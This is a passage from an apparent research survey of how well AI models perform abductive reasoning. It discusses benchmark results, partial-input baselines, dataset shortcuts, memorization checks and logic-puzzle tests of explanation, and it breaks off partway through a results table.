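Guo and colleagues also tested whether models do better when they can inspect the evidence more actively. They ran four models inside Claude Code or Codex, programs that let a model write and run code. The models used these programs to enlarge parts of an image or extract extra frames from a video. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2 to 57.7 percent, and GPT-6-astra's from 54.4 to 59.3 percent.

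Tools helped more with questions about past events than with most others. The four models' average score on these questions rose from 34.9 to 55.3 percent, while on physical causes it rose from 47.6 to 56.0. In a related example about motives, a man in a 20-minute film approaches a couple, and the question is what he noticed. Without tools, GPT-6-astra gave the plausible but wrong answer that the woman was peering at him through opera glasses. With tools, it narrowed the film down to a few seconds, enlarged the frames and found that she had dropped her handkerchief, which it had missed before.

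Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from seeing better, since the Claude models wrote more than ten times as much reasoning with the tools as without them. But longer reasoning alone seems to help less than the tools do. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the overall score rose by about 11 points for GPT-6-astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

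GPT-6-astra scored 50, 48, 64, 50 and 56 percent on past events as the reasoning setting increased. Guo and colleagues note the 14-point drop after the third setting and suggest that these questions don't mainly require deliberate reasoning. But the drop could easily be luck, since 14 points is only seven questions and the model had one attempt at each.

### Is the problem seeing or explaining?

Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53 percent to perception errors, where the tested model misread something visible, such as which way a person was facing. It attributed another 41 percent to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, such as a motive or an earlier event. It attributed only 5 percent to reasoning errors, where the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

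One perception failure concerns horses harnessed to a plough. The question is whether the chains between them are bearing the plough's weight. GPT-6-astra answered no, on the grounds that the chains droop. According to the reference answer, they are straight and taut. Drooping chains wouldn't be pulling anything, so the reasoning is fine, but the observation is wrong.

Most failed abductions would belong in the 41 percent, because abduction goes from something visible to something that isn't. The 5 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that abduction is rarely the problem. About half of the 41 percent, or 21 percent of all failures, are answers that missed the decisive clue. This label covers both failing to see the clue and failing to use it, which could produce the same answer. One image shows a robot lying upside down, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself.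 GPT-6-sol answered that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels. The model may not have detected that the robot was upside down, or it may have detected this but failed to connect it with the question.

The perception group is uncertain too, because it includes mistakes about a person's role, which often has to be inferred. Labeling the cause of a wrong answer is itself an abduction, and Claude Opus 5 had very little evidence for it. It was given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, which for GPT-6-astra is usually a sentence or two.

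Experiments that change a model's input are more convincing. On the HSS videos, GPT-6-astra scored 33.8 percent with at most 10 frames per video and 51.7 percent with up to 500. The questions were the same, so the difference of about 18 points depended on how much of the video the model received.

Ventura and colleagues also replaced the pictures in NL-Eye with the written descriptions used to create them. GPT-4o scored 80 percent with these descriptions and Claude 3 Opus scored 81 percent, close to the 85 percent that people scored with pictures. Claude 3 Opus had scored only 15 percent with pictures. But GPT-4o scored between 29 and 40 percent when it worked from captions written by vision-language models. They conclude that the models can reason about these situations and that the failure is mainly visual.

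That is probably mostly right, but the human descriptions also pick out the details that matter. The person who wrote "a wet floor without a warning sign" already knew that the sign would decide the question. A photograph of the same corridor also shows the lighting, the walls and the man's clothes, and the viewer has to work out which detail is relevant. Doing so is arguably part of abduction, and a model given the written description can skip it.

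Chinchure and colleagues used descriptions that were less likely to give away the clue, because the people who wrote them were just describing short clips. On 150 Detective questions, adding these descriptions to the video raised the score of LLaVA-Video, a small model from 2024, from 58.6 to 65.0 percent. Adding a person's account of how the beginning and the aftermath differed raised it to 68.6 percent. Together, these additions closed only about a third of the gap to the human score of 90.0 percent. The descriptions may have left out important details, but weak reasoning probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

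Black Swan also has a task called Reporter, in which the model sees the whole video and chooses the best description of it, so there is little to infer. People scored 95.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 79.3 percent. That gap is 16 points, compared with 25 points on Detective, where the model can't see the event. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different answer options, but it suggests that well over half of the gap on Detective exists even without abduction.

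A more direct test would ask about the visible facts before asking for an explanation. For the plough, the model would first say whether the chains are straight or drooping. Researchers could then score explanations only on questions where the model had the facts right. If GPT-6-astra scored close to 93 percent on those, its low score on HSS would be mostly due to errors in perceiving the visible facts.

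### When the "explanation" is an effect

Several of these tests also include predictions. In VAR, one video shows a man falling off a horse, lying hurt on the ground and then being taken to the hospital. If the test hides the middle event, a model can infer the injury from the trip to the hospital, which is abduction. But VAR also allows a version that hides the last event and labels the trip to the hospital as the "explanation", even though the trip is a result of the fall and doesn't explain it. Liang and colleagues define abduction broadly enough to include this. They give the example of inferring from a sister's hurried departure that she will be late for class, although her fear of being late, rather than her actual lateness, would explain the hurry.

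At least half of the examples in NL-Eye go from a cause to an effect, such as from a whole carrot to a grated one. In others, neither image shows a cause of the other. One premise image shows a wallet with a family photograph, and the model has to choose between a man's hand with a wedding ring and one without. The ring doesn't explain the photograph, and a model can answer correctly just by knowing that the two tend to go together. The models did better on examples where both images show the same moment than on those that required finding a cause or an effect.

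The prediction questions in HSS limit what its overall score can show about abduction, though they aren't a flaw, since HSS isn't presented as a test of abduction. One question asks whether the letter T in a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. A model has to judge depth and predict a fall to answer it, but doesn't have to explain anything.

Black Swan's third task, Forecaster, tests prediction, which the paper explicitly classifies as not abductive. The model sees only the beginning of a video and writes what might happen next. Raters gave GPT-4o's predictions 3.7 out of 5 for correctness and people's 3.4. When the aftermath was visible and the task was to explain it, GPT-4o's written answers received 3.4 and people's 4.1. The human answers covered only 20 videos, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the reversal makes sense. Many things could plausibly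 follow the opening of a video, so raters can accept almost any sensible prediction, whereas far fewer explanations can account for a known aftermath.

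## How much of a score can be earned without the evidence?

Withholding the pictures cut GPT-6-astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense from 53.6 to 6.6 percent. This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline. Researchers remove part of each question to see how often a model can still answer correctly. Models can earn a larger share of their score without the evidence on ART, parts of Sherlock and many popular visual benchmarks. But a good reasoner finds some explanations more plausible than others before seeing any evidence, so a high score without it doesn't always mean that a test is flawed.

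### Where the method comes from

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for entailment tests, which give a premise and a claim and ask whether the claim follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. (Researchers call the claim a "hypothesis", although it doesn't explain anything.) In one question from SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, the claim is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, and nobody can answer the question without the premise.

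Poliak and colleagues trained a model on the claims alone. On SNLI it chose the right label 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. The model beat that strategy on six of the ten datasets they tried.

The likely reason is how people write. SNLI's crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one claim for each label, and some words became much more common under one label than under the others. The share of a word's uses that carry a given label is

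p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Suppose, as a made-up example, that "sleeping" appeared in 100 claims and 80 of them were contradictions. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever it found that word would be right on 80 percent of those claims.

Story Cloze, a test from the people who collected ART's stories, had a similar problem. It asks a model to pick the right one of two endings for a four-sentence story. One system achieved the best results of its time by ignoring the story and using only the writing style of the endings.

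### ART with the observations withheld

When Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced ART in 2019, they included partial-input baselines by training several versions of BERT, each on different parts of the question. The table also gives results for the version of ART that they filtered with GPT instead of BERT. Each share is a fraction of the above-chance score that BERT earned when given the whole question.

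| What BERT received | ART | Share | GPT-filtered version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.4% | 0 | 50.1% | 0 |
| The two hypotheses | 59.5% | 50% | 55.9% | 26% |
| Hypotheses and first observation | 63.5% | 72% | 63.9% | 63% |
| Hypotheses and second observation | 66.6% | 89% | 68.1% | 82% |
| Everything | 68.6% | 100% | 72.0% | 100% |

BERT scored 18.2 points above chance when it was given both observations and the hypotheses. It scored half that, 9.1 points above chance, when it was given only the hypotheses and not the observations they were supposed to explain. Adding the second observation brought it to about nine tenths of the 18.2 points, and adding the first contributed only 2 more points.

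The filtering exaggerates these shares because it specifically lowered BERT's score on the full input. On the GPT-filtered version, a model given only the hypotheses gets about a quarter of the above-chance score. Adding the first observation to the rest of the input raises the score by 3.9 points, which is still a small gain for a test meant to require both observations.

The shares also apply only to BERT, not to newer models. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0 percent on ART in 2026. If it scored 59.5 percent from the hypotheses alone, as BERT did, that would be only about a fifth of its above-chance score. But it would probably score higher than BERT from the hypotheses alone, and the share depends on how much higher.

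### A prior is not a shortcut

BERT can earn half of its above-chance score without the full evidence, but Bayes' rule suggests that this isn't cheating. For an ART question, the rule multiplies two factors, one of which is the prior, P(h | O₁). A model given the hypotheses and the first observation can estimate this prior. A model given only the hypotheses can estimate P(h), which is a cruder prior but still a legitimate part of the calculation.

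In one ART question, Kat is hungry at lunchtime, and later she and her coworkers enjoy a nice lunch outside. The hypotheses are that she went to get a salad and that she decided to take a nap instead of eating. Someone who saw only the hypotheses might well choose the salad because people get salads more often than they skip a meal to sleep, which would be a sound use of a prior. But if crowdworkers often used "instead of" when they turned a good hypothesis into a bad one, a model could also choose the salad because it had learned to avoid that phrase. Both methods give the same answer, so the 59.5 percent may reflect any mixture of the two.

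Poliak and colleagues likewise conceded that success on entailment without the premise may be justifiable if it comes from knowledge about the world, but not if it comes from irregularities in the data.

Giving people only the hypotheses could help show whether BERT's result comes from priors about everyday events or from patterns in the writing. People have priors about events such as lunch, but they haven't studied thousands of edited sentences. If they scored about 60 percent, priors could explain BERT's result, whereas a score of 50 percent would point to patterns in the writing.

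One simple shortcut, choosing the hypothesis most similar to the observations, does seem to fail on ART. In *Embarrassingly Simple Performance Prediction for Abductive Natural Language Inference*, Kadiķis, Srivastav and Klinger (2022) used 17 language models to turn the observations and each hypothesis into vectors, then picked the hypothesis whose vector was closer to that of the observations. This was right between 48.8 and 52.7 percent of the time, and random guessing on that many questions would usually score within 2.5 points of 50 percent. Similarity presumably doesn't help because the wrong hypotheses also had to stay on topic. When Kadiķis and colleagues trained classifiers on top of the same models, the best one scored 88.5 percent. The classifiers learned something more useful than similarity, but we can't tell from the score whether it was abduction or crowdworkers' habits.

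### Do models use the shortcuts they could use?

A model that receives the whole question may not use a shortcut in the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing premises so that the right answer changed while the claim stayed the same. In one question, the original premise has a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the claim about a desert. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the claim follows.

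They made 600 such edits to questions that a simpler model had answered correctly from the claim alone or from loose words and phrases. A model that relied on the claim would tend to repeat the old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the flawed data, but on the SNLI questions it was still right 76 to 90 percent of the time for five of the six kinds of change. For the sixth, in which the edit made a neutral claim true, it was right only 42 percent of the time. A classifier that used only short runs of words scored 16 percent.

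RoBERTa averaged 73 percent on these edited questions, compared with 91 percent on ordinary ones. Some of that drop may come from reliance on shortcuts, and some from odd scenes such as oxen in the Sahara. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not as proof that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and concludes that some models do rely on patterns in the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

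*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a stricter check to models that locate the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. The researchers move a suspected giveaway elsewhere in the record and leave the mistake where it was. If the model's answer changes, the giveaway must be the reason.

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by hiding code words in SNLI. For example, the code word A in the premise and B in the claim together mean "follows", while A with F means "contradicts". Neither word reveals the answer by itself, so a model that gets only the premise or only the claim can't use the code words to beat chance, but a model that gets both can score 100 percent without understanding the sentences.

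Real data contain milder versions of this. BERT scored 70.1 percent on SNLI from the claim alone, and 74.6 percent when Feng and colleagues added only the last noun of the premise. Adding the word "camera" was enough to make BERT label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children near cameras in photo captions are usually smiling. ART could have similar links between a word in an observation and a word in a hypothesis, and the hypotheses-only baseline would not detect them.

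### Answering from the options alone

The models in those experiments had trained on the dataset they were tested on. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that general language models can also choose right answers without the evidence after only 5 to 25 examples. They gave four models the answer options from three general benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B scored 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, a four-option test of how a passage continues. People wrote the right endings and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed some answers.

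They also considered a more impressive possibility, that a model works out the missing question. This would itself be abduction, with the options as the observation and the question as the hypothesis that explains them. They had each model write a question that fits the options and then answer it. They checked a sample of Llama's attempts on ARC, a set of school science questions (not to be confused with ART). In 43 cases Llama wrote a sensible question and chose the right answer, and 42 percent of those questions had the same meaning as the original. When Llama chose a wrong answer, none of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

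The follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), tested 12 newer models. GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC without the questions, about twice the score expected from guessing. Letting models reason first usually helped when they had the whole question, but it helped in only 15 of 36 combinations when they had just the options.

Models' reasoning traces, the steps they write before answering, show both good and bad strategies. In some traces, the model rules out options that are false whatever the question is, such as spiders eating grass. In others, it picks "1.5" because it is the "messiest" number. When models guessed the missing question in their traces on ARC, the guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time if the answer was right and 9 percent if it was wrong. A trace may not record how a model reached its answer,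 but these traces passed several checks, such as whether GPT-5 could predict the answer from the trace.

One case shows how to repair a question whose options give away the answer. The question asks which of four things could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini switched to the glass bottle, which is wrong.

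ART offers only two options, so a model has less material from which to reconstruct a story. But the wrong options all began as edited copies of good ones, and a model might be able to guess which option is the copy.

### Rewording the hypotheses

A model that relies on such traces of editing should do worse when someone rewords the sentences. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) had crowdworkers reword the hypotheses in 250 ART questions, producing about eight versions of each question. In one question, a phone lanyard breaks and the narrator's wife repairs it. The original hypotheses are "It looked like it was ripped or torn" and "It didn't look like it was ripped or torn", and the edited copy is easy to guess. In a reworded version, the lanyard either "seemed to be split and frayed" or "did not appear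 to be damaged".

DeBERTa, a model that Microsoft researchers released in 2021, scored 85.6 percent on the original wording of these 250 questions and 73.5 percent on the new versions. The sample has more hard questions than ART as a whole. After Srikanth and colleagues adjusted for this, DeBERTa scored 77.3 percent on the new versions, compared with 90.6 percent on ART's full test set. RoBERTa's score barely changed, at 81.5 percent on the new versions and 83.5 percent on the test set. DeBERTa led RoBERTa by 7 points on the test set but trailed it by 4 on the new versions.

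They also measured how consistent a model is across versions of the same question. If θ is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, the chance that two versions are both right or both wrong, averaged over all questions, is

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²]

Suppose two models both score 80 percent. One gets every version of four questions right and every version of a fifth wrong, so its consistency is 100 percent and none of its errors are due to wording. The other gets 80 percent of the versions of every question right, so its consistency is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 percent, and all of its errors may be due to wording.

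DeBERTa's consistency was 79.7 percent. The lowest possible consistency at its accuracy is about 65 percent, so the wording had a large effect on whether it answered correctly. People also find some phrasings harder than others, and the rules allowed workers to add small details, so this doesn't prove that DeBERTa used a shortcut. But if it had understood the stories as well as its test score suggests, it should have lost less than 12 points on rewordings of the same stories.

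### Sherlock with parts of the picture withheld

Hessel and colleagues withheld parts of the input from one of their smaller CLIP models. The table gives the model's scores on retrieval, where random guessing would score 0.1 percent, and on comparison, where it would score about 0.

| What CLIP received | Retrieval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image with the region marked | 30.5% | 21.2 |
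| Only the region | 24.8% | 17.8 |
| Only the surroundings | 18.9% | 16.3 |
| Whole image with no region marked | 18.1% | 19.0 |
| Only the position and size of the boxes | 1.3% | 1.4 |

The last row is a blind test in which the model received the candidate inferences and a blank image with a box on it. It scored close to chance on both tasks. Some sentences may sound more plausible than others by themselves, which might explain much of BERT's hypotheses-only score on ART, but this adds almost nothing to the score on Sherlock.

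Marking the region affects retrieval scores a lot but comparison scores very little. This is a weakness of the comparison task, because its raters were supposed to consider whether the marked region supports each inference. A model can apparently earn most of its comparison score by judging whether an inference suits the picture as a whole.

The localization task, in which the model matches inferences to the workers' boxes, has a larger problem. Without the picture, the model got 57.3 percent right using the position and size of the boxes, compared with 30.0 percent for random matching and 85.3 percent with the picture. It therefore achieved about half of its improvement over chance without seeing the picture, possibly because a box around most of the picture suits an inference about the place or the time of day, while a small box suits an inference about an object. This is real knowledge,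 but it has little to do with explaining what the box contains.

Hessel and colleagues also worried that a clue might lead to the same inference every time, as a soccer ball might always lead to "the owner plays soccer". They trained T5, a text-only model, to produce inferences from written clues. On the comparison task it scored 19.3 without the picture, while the best CLIP model scored 27.1 with the picture but without the written clue. For the clue "chipped paint and rusted umbrella poles", T5's inference was that the area was in disrepair. The worker had written that this beach furniture stays outside at night, an inference that requires knowing what the objects are.

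T5 did have some of the evidence, though, because the clue is an observation that a person had already found and put into words. Its score of 19.3 is better read as a measure of how well a model can do by explaining one detail without the rest of the scene. On this task, that was about 70 percent of CLIP's score with the picture.

### Visual benchmarks without the picture

Blind tests of general visual benchmarks have given worrying results. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models the questions and options from three video benchmarks without the videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on all three:

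| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-4o, no video | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no video |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 47.0% | 58.2% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 38.6% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 46.6% | 63.4% |

Models can reportedly answer 40 to 60 percent of the questions from text alone. This is a slight overstatement because it includes lucky guesses. A model that knew the answer to 44 percent of the VideoMME questions and guessed the rest would score 58 percent.

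Many of the blind answers come from common sense. One question from a related training set asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. No one needs a video to answer that, because the prior, in Bayesian terms, is so strong that the evidence hardly matters. The model's reasoning is fine, but the question doesn't test whether it can use a video.

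VideoMME tried to prevent models from scoring without the evidence by removing questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Newer models contain more knowledge and can answer more of the remaining questions that way, so this kind of filter goes out of date.

Still images have the same problem. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images. The models scored 66.7 percent on AI2D, which asks about science diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, which has college-level questions. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7 percent of all the questions because the models answered them too often without the image.

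Models do poorly on other visual tests without the images. For *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten sets and cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. Without the images, 20 models scored between 49 and 60 percent. With the images, the best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5 percent. Many of these questions are about small details or how objects are arranged, which models can't work out from general knowledge.

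### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test has a blind spot of its own, because it measures only what a model can already answer. It misses patterns that a model could learn from similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend looking for these before releasing a benchmark:

1. Split the test questions into five groups.
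2. Train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four groups, without the images.
3. Score it on the fifth group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.
4. Subtract the score that the same model had before training.

The score before training reflects mostly general knowledge. The gain reflects patterns in the test itself.

On VSI-Bench, which asks about space and distance in videos, the text-only model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 percent. On CV-Bench, which asks similar questions about images, it rose from 47.3 to 60.3 percent. The patterns are easy to understand. For example, more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is a set of books, the books are the right answer 60 times out of 64.

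On MMMU, by contrast, training changed the score by less than a point, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. So GPT-4o seems to have relied on knowledge there, whereas a model could do well on VSI-Bench by learning how the benchmark's makers wrote the questions.

BERT scored 59.5 percent on ART from the hypotheses alone, but it had been trained on ART first, so its score combines priors with patterns learned from the dataset. Testing a current model on the hypotheses alone, before and after training on ART, would help separate the two. The separation would be imperfect, because the model may already have learned crowdworkers' habits from other datasets or from ART itself.

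### Filtering, matched questions and free-form answers

The adversarial filtering used for ART is the most common remedy. It penalizes the model used for filtering more than other models, and it can leave shortcuts in place. Given only the hypotheses, BERT scored 59.5 percent on the version filtered with BERT and 55.9 percent on the version filtered with GPT. The filter used the whole question, so a pair of hypotheses could pass the filter because the observations led BERT to the wrong answer, even if the hypotheses alone favored the right one.

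Feng and colleagues add that filtering may only make a test just hard enough for the filtering model to fail. SWAG, a test of predicting what happens next, used simple models as filters, and BERT then solved it easily. Filtering also removes good questions, such as those where an explanation is right mainly because the alternative is absurd, even though rejecting absurd explanations is part of abduction.

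Pruning can work better when it targets known patterns. Brown and colleagues removed 54 percent of the questions in VSI-Bench, using rules aimed at patterns they had found. For one model that had trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 percent, while the score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gain from the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gain at 12.4. However, the gain grew this much for only two models, and the shorter test has a different mix of questions.

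Another remedy is to make small edits to the observations. Editing the hypotheses, as ART's workers did, can leave traces, and this would avoid them. For example, Kat's story could end with her waking up at her desk, still hungry, which would make the nap the better explanation. If every question had a twin like this, with the same hypotheses and the opposite answer, a model that ignored the observations would get one of each pair right and score 50 percent. A higher score would require using the observations. However, someone would have to write a good twin for every question, and patterns that link an observation to a hypothesis could still remain.

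Free-form questions have no answer options for a model to compare or guess between. This is probably one reason GPT-6-astra did so badly on Humanity's Sixth Sense without the pictures. But the wording of a question can still suggest an answer, and free-form answers are harder to grade.

### Answers in the training data

A model may also score well because its training data included the test. ART carries a less obvious risk too, because its observations come from ROCStories, which is also public. A model that has memorized one of these stories can draw on the original middle, even if it was never trained on ART. That middle won't always match the correct answer written by crowdworkers, but it could often help.

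In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the answers to multiple-choice questions. They replaced all four options with the correct answer, left them blank, or removed them, then asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that had memorized the question could reliably give the original letter. The models did better than always choosing the most common letter in only one trial, and then barely, so there was no strong evidence of memorization.

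That is reassuring about four models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, but it doesn't cover ART or newer models. It would also miss a model that had memorized the right answer's text without its letter. Rewording gives some protection because a memorized sentence no longer matches, though a model could still recognize the story. New questions are safer, and they would also make blind scores easier to interpret, since a model that has memorized a test can also answer it without the evidence.

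Of these checks, only the blind test of Humanity's Sixth Sense used a current model on questions that include abduction. ART's withheld-input scores come from BERT in 2019, and Sherlock's from CLIP and T5 in 2022. The newest model in the rewording experiment was a version of GPT-3, which scored close to chance on ART with either wording. These results can't show what Gemini-3.8-Flash, which scored 94.0 percent on ART, would score from the hypotheses alone. Finding out would only require deleting the two observations from each prompt and running the test again.

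## Do models still find the explanation when familiar content is removed?

A model can often pick the right explanation from knowledge of what usually happens, without using the evidence. Test designers can prevent this by replacing familiar things with invented ones and stating every rule the model needs. Knowledge of the real world then helps little, and a program can check the answer by logic instead of relying on human opinion.

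### Finding the missing fact

Suppose a puzzle contains these three statements:

1. Anything that is a wumpus and is cold is sleepy.
2. Every dalpist is a wumpus.
3. Fae is cold.

The model has to explain why Fae is sleepy, which doesn't follow yet because nothing establishes that Fae is a wumpus. If we add "Fae is a wumpus", it follows from the first rule. "Fae is a dalpist" also works, because the second rule then makes Fae a wumpus. A program can test any proposed fact by adding it and applying the rules until nothing new follows.

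Either hypothesis would make the observation certain, so in Bayesian terms both have a likelihood of 1 and only their priors can distinguish them. "Fae is a wumpus" must be at least as probable as "Fae is a dalpist", because every dalpist is a wumpus, but the puzzle gives no other information about how common either is. Priors normally come from everyday knowledge, which doesn't cover invented categories.

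### Three similar tests with very different scores

Tafjord, Dalvi and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, included an early task of this kind. Its rules use ordinary words in arbitrary combinations, such as "Kind people are young", so general knowledge is of little use. Young, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AbductionRules*, and Xu and colleagues, in a dataset called NeuLR, also ask for missing facts. *Wiring the 'Why'* gives results for all three:

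| Test | What the model must write | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Every fact that would complete the proof by itself | 400 | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| AbductionRules | One missing fact | 250 | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| NeuLR | One missing fact | 250 | 52.4% | 70.8% |

ProofWriter's scores are low largely because an answer must include every correct fact to get credit. A model that answered only "Fae is a wumpus" would get none, because it left out "Fae is a dalpist". If every question had three correct facts and a model had an independent 60 percent chance of finding each one, it would find all three only 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³), even if it never gave a wrong one.

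A second measure, F1, gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

The answer with only one of the two facts about Fae would have an F1 of 2/3, or 67 percent. GPT-5.4's average F1 on ProofWriter was 61.6 percent, so many of its failures must have been partly right.

The gap between AbductionRules and NeuLR is harder to explain, since the answer in both is a single fact. *Wiring the 'Why'* suggests that AbductionRules is easy because its answers are short and tightly constrained. On NeuLR, GPT-5.4's answers were 89.3 percent similar to the correct ones when compared character by character, which the survey takes as a sign of near misses. But wrong answers in these puzzles naturally resemble right ones. "Fae is a dalpist" and "Fae is a wumpus" are about 69 percent similar by this measure, although they are different hypotheses.

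All the scores above come from answers given immediately, without written reasoning. *AbductionBench* tested models on 50 questions each from ProofWriter and NeuLR. With written reasoning, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 44.0 percent on ProofWriter and 66.0 percent on NeuLR. Gemma-4-E2B, a much smaller model, scored 52.7 percent on ProofWriter, while the larger Gemma-4-E4B scored 17.3 percent. This erratic ranking suggests that the exact-match scores depend on how models format their answers as well as how they reason.

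### Do models find the simplest explanation?

When several hypotheses would each make the observations certain, one common way to choose among them is Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations, other things being equal. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models apply this principle. The first version was titled *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, and a 2026 revision added GPT-5.4.

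Each puzzle describes a hierarchy of invented kinds and leaves out some of the facts about it. In one of the easiest, dalpists are liquid, rainy and brown, and so is Jerry. The intended explanation is that Jerry is a dalpist. A model could also repeat the three observations about Jerry as its hypotheses, which would logically imply the observations but not explain them.

Sun and Saparov therefore use three measures. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses account for every observation. Strong accuracy requires the intended, simplest set. The third measure, quality, depends on how much work each hypothesis does:

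q = (U / n) / (U* / n*)

Here n is the number of hypotheses in the model's answer, and U is the total number of times the proofs of the observations use them. U* and n* are the same counts for the intended answer. "Jerry is a dalpist" is one hypothesis that helps to prove three observations, so U*/n* is 3. An answer that repeats the observations has three hypotheses that prove one observation each, so U/n is 1 and the quality is 1/3. If the hypotheses don't account for every observation, the quality is 0. In a check with 100 puzzles, the measure agreed with the majority of three human judges 79 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

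All seven models scored above 80 percent when the hierarchy had one level and the puzzle had one hidden fact. With several hidden facts, most models fell from above 80 percent to below 50 percent when the hierarchy grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. In small hierarchies, they accounted for the observations almost every time but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Common errors included restating an observation, adding an unnecessary hypothesis, and reversing a relation, as in "all mammals are cats".

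This may underestimate the models, because in the paper's sample prompts Sun and Saparov ask for hypotheses that "explain all observations" but never for as few as possible. A model that adds an unnecessary hypothesis has still followed the prompt. When they included eight solved puzzles of the same size in the prompt, strong accuracy and quality improved on the larger hierarchies. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from prompts that don't make clear which kind of answer is wanted.

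The simplest explanation is correct by design in these puzzles, because a program built each puzzle by hiding a few facts. Real causes are not always so simple, and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that people give simplicity too much weight.

### Exceptions that explain and exceptions that don't

Sometimes the surprising fact is that a normally reliable rule has failed. For example, the rule that birds fly wrongly predicts that a particular penguin flies. Exempting only that penguin removes the conflict, but it is ad hoc, and the rule will still be wrong about the next penguin. Exempting all birds loses the rule's correct predictions. Exempting all penguins is best because it covers the cases that are alike.

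*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) builds tasks of this kind from the Gene Ontology, a public database about what genes do. The model supplies a missing fact, a missing rule or an exception, and a program works out the consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks. But a simple program also solved them all, and only 36 involve exceptions.

An exception counts as correct only if it removes the failed prediction and leaves every other prediction unchanged. If the theory included a second penguin, this rule would accept an exception for the first penguin alone and reject one for all penguins, because the broader exception would also remove the prediction about the second penguin. Cooper and colleagues recognize that the test doesn't measure whether an exception has a sensible scope. They are developing a version that specifies which other predictions should change.

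The other four models' failures are weak evidence about their reasoning. Of the 1,054 failures, 652 were answers that broke the required format, 366 hit the length limit, and only 36 were properly formed answers that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one prompt style and all 336 with another.

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) makes it harder for ad hoc answers to succeed by requiring one exception rule that works in several small worlds at once. The puzzles use only letters, but with everyday meanings filled in, a default might be that anyone who supervises a trainee wears a badge. Suppose two offices each have one supervisor without a badge, and each of these supervisors shares a desk with someone. The rule "Anyone who shares a desk is an exception" then repairs the default in both offices. But it also exempts people who share a desk and do wear a badge, and those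 unnecessary exceptions count against it.

Exceptions must be counted because a model could repair any of these rules by exempting everyone. Batzoglou compares the count with the fewest exceptions that could repair each world, then tries the rule on five new worlds. The table shows five of the eleven models, tested between January and March 2026. Length is roughly the number of symbols and operators in the rule.

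| Model | Works in the original worlds | Works in the new worlds | Extra exceptions per original world | Length of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 14.7 |
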